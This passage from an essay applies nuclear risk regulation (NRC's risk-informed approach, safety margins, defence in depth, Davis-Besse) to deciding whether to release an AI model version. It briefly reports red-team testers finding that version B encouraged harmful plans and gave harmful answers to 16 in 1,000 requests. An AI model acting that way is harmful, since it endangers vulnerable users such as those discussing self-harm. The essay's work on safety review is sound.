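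Some experts resist putting such judgements in numbers at all, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did. Pooled probabilities are still subjective, and a reader who sees only "23%" on a slide can't tell that it came from twelve guesses.

For the decision on version B, the most useful estimate would be the missing figure for A. The organiser could ask each tester separately to estimate, with a range, how many of the twelve would have seen A encourage harmful plans. If the pooled estimate were three, with a range from one to six, the memo would be little reason to prefer A. If it were zero or one, the committee would have good grounds to wait. The company could then run the test on A and keep the result as a seed question for next time.

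### What nuclear regulators do with a calculated risk

Engineers at American nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways a reactor could fail, estimates the chance of each step and adds up the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has dealt with calculated risks since the 1970s, rejects decisions based on that number alone, which it calls "risk-based". It uses the term "risk-informed" for decisions based on the number together with other considerations.

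The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how this works when a plant's owner wants to change something, such as how often staff test a backup pump. An increase of less than one in a million in the yearly chance of reactor core damage counts as very small. The NRC will normally consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is below about one in 10,000. It normally won't consider a larger increase.

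A small enough number doesn't settle the matter. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption, and the owner must monitor its effects afterwards. Two more conditions protect against errors in the calculation itself:

- The plant must keep enough safety margin, meaning the gap between the stress that engineers expect a part to bear and the stress at which it would fail.
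- The change must respect defence in depth, the practice of using several independent barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. A reactor's fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, inside a steel vessel, inside a containment building.

The NRC wouldn't let an owner remove the containment building even if the owner calculated that it made almost no difference to the total risk, because the calculation might be wrong and the building would protect people from failures it left out. Under this approach, a good number isn't supposed to make up for a missing barrier. When scores on the CJS scale are added up, by contrast, a low value on one axis can offset a high value on another.

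The approach can fail. In 2001 the NRC wanted the reactor lids of certain plants inspected for cracks by the end of the year, but it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run until mid-February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (2004), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the estimate was flawed and too low. Even that low estimate exceeded the levels of risk the NRC generally accepts. The NRC had not always followed its own guide and had mostly not recorded how it applied the guide.

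In that case the NRC overrode a number that supported caution. Treating a number as "one input among several" can let decision-makers do whatever is convenient. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic's thresholds. The remedy works only if each condition is written down in advance and somebody checks it separately.

AI companies have no equivalent of the calculated risk, which nuclear engineers can base on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail. A refusal rate is more like a test of one valve than an estimate for the whole plant. This strengthens the case for the other conditions, which matter most when the risk calculation is poor.

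Under such a rule, the company would have to meet several conditions to release version B. B would have to score at least as well as A on the shared tests. For safety margin, it would have to behave properly even in conversations longer and more insistent than nearly all real ones. For defence in depth, a separate system would have to watch for signs of self-harm and direct the user to human help, whatever B writes. The company would then release B to a small share of users, monitor conversations about self-harm, and withdraw it if failures passed a preset level. B's 98.4% refusal rate satisfies only the first condition, and the memo suggests that B would fail the second.

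### Showing the evidence in one format

An easier change would be to show the safety score and the red-team findings in the same format on the slide. In the experiment about promoting an engineer, choices shifted only when the two attributes appeared in different formats. Nobody appears to have tested this in a release review, so it is only a suggestion worth trying.

Describing all the evidence in words would treat scores and findings equally but lose information, since "refuses almost all harmful requests" describes both 97.1% and 98.4%. Putting it all in numbers would keep that precision but again reduce the memo to "3 out of 12".

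It may be better to show each piece of evidence as both a number and an example. The slide could show one of B's harmful answers, which it gave to 16 in every 1,000 test requests, next to the refusal rate, and an extract from one of the testers' conversations next to the count of testers. The person preparing the slide should choose both examples by the same rule, such as the most typical failure, because showing a shocking transcript beside a dull one would bias the comparison again.

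Matching the formats wouldn't deal with the other bias, which is to give more weight to attributes that both options share. Slovic and MacPhillamy found this bias even when every attribute was a number. The slide therefore also needs an entry in the empty cell for A, such as "Not tested; our testers' best guess is 1 to 6 of 12", which is harder to skip than a blank.
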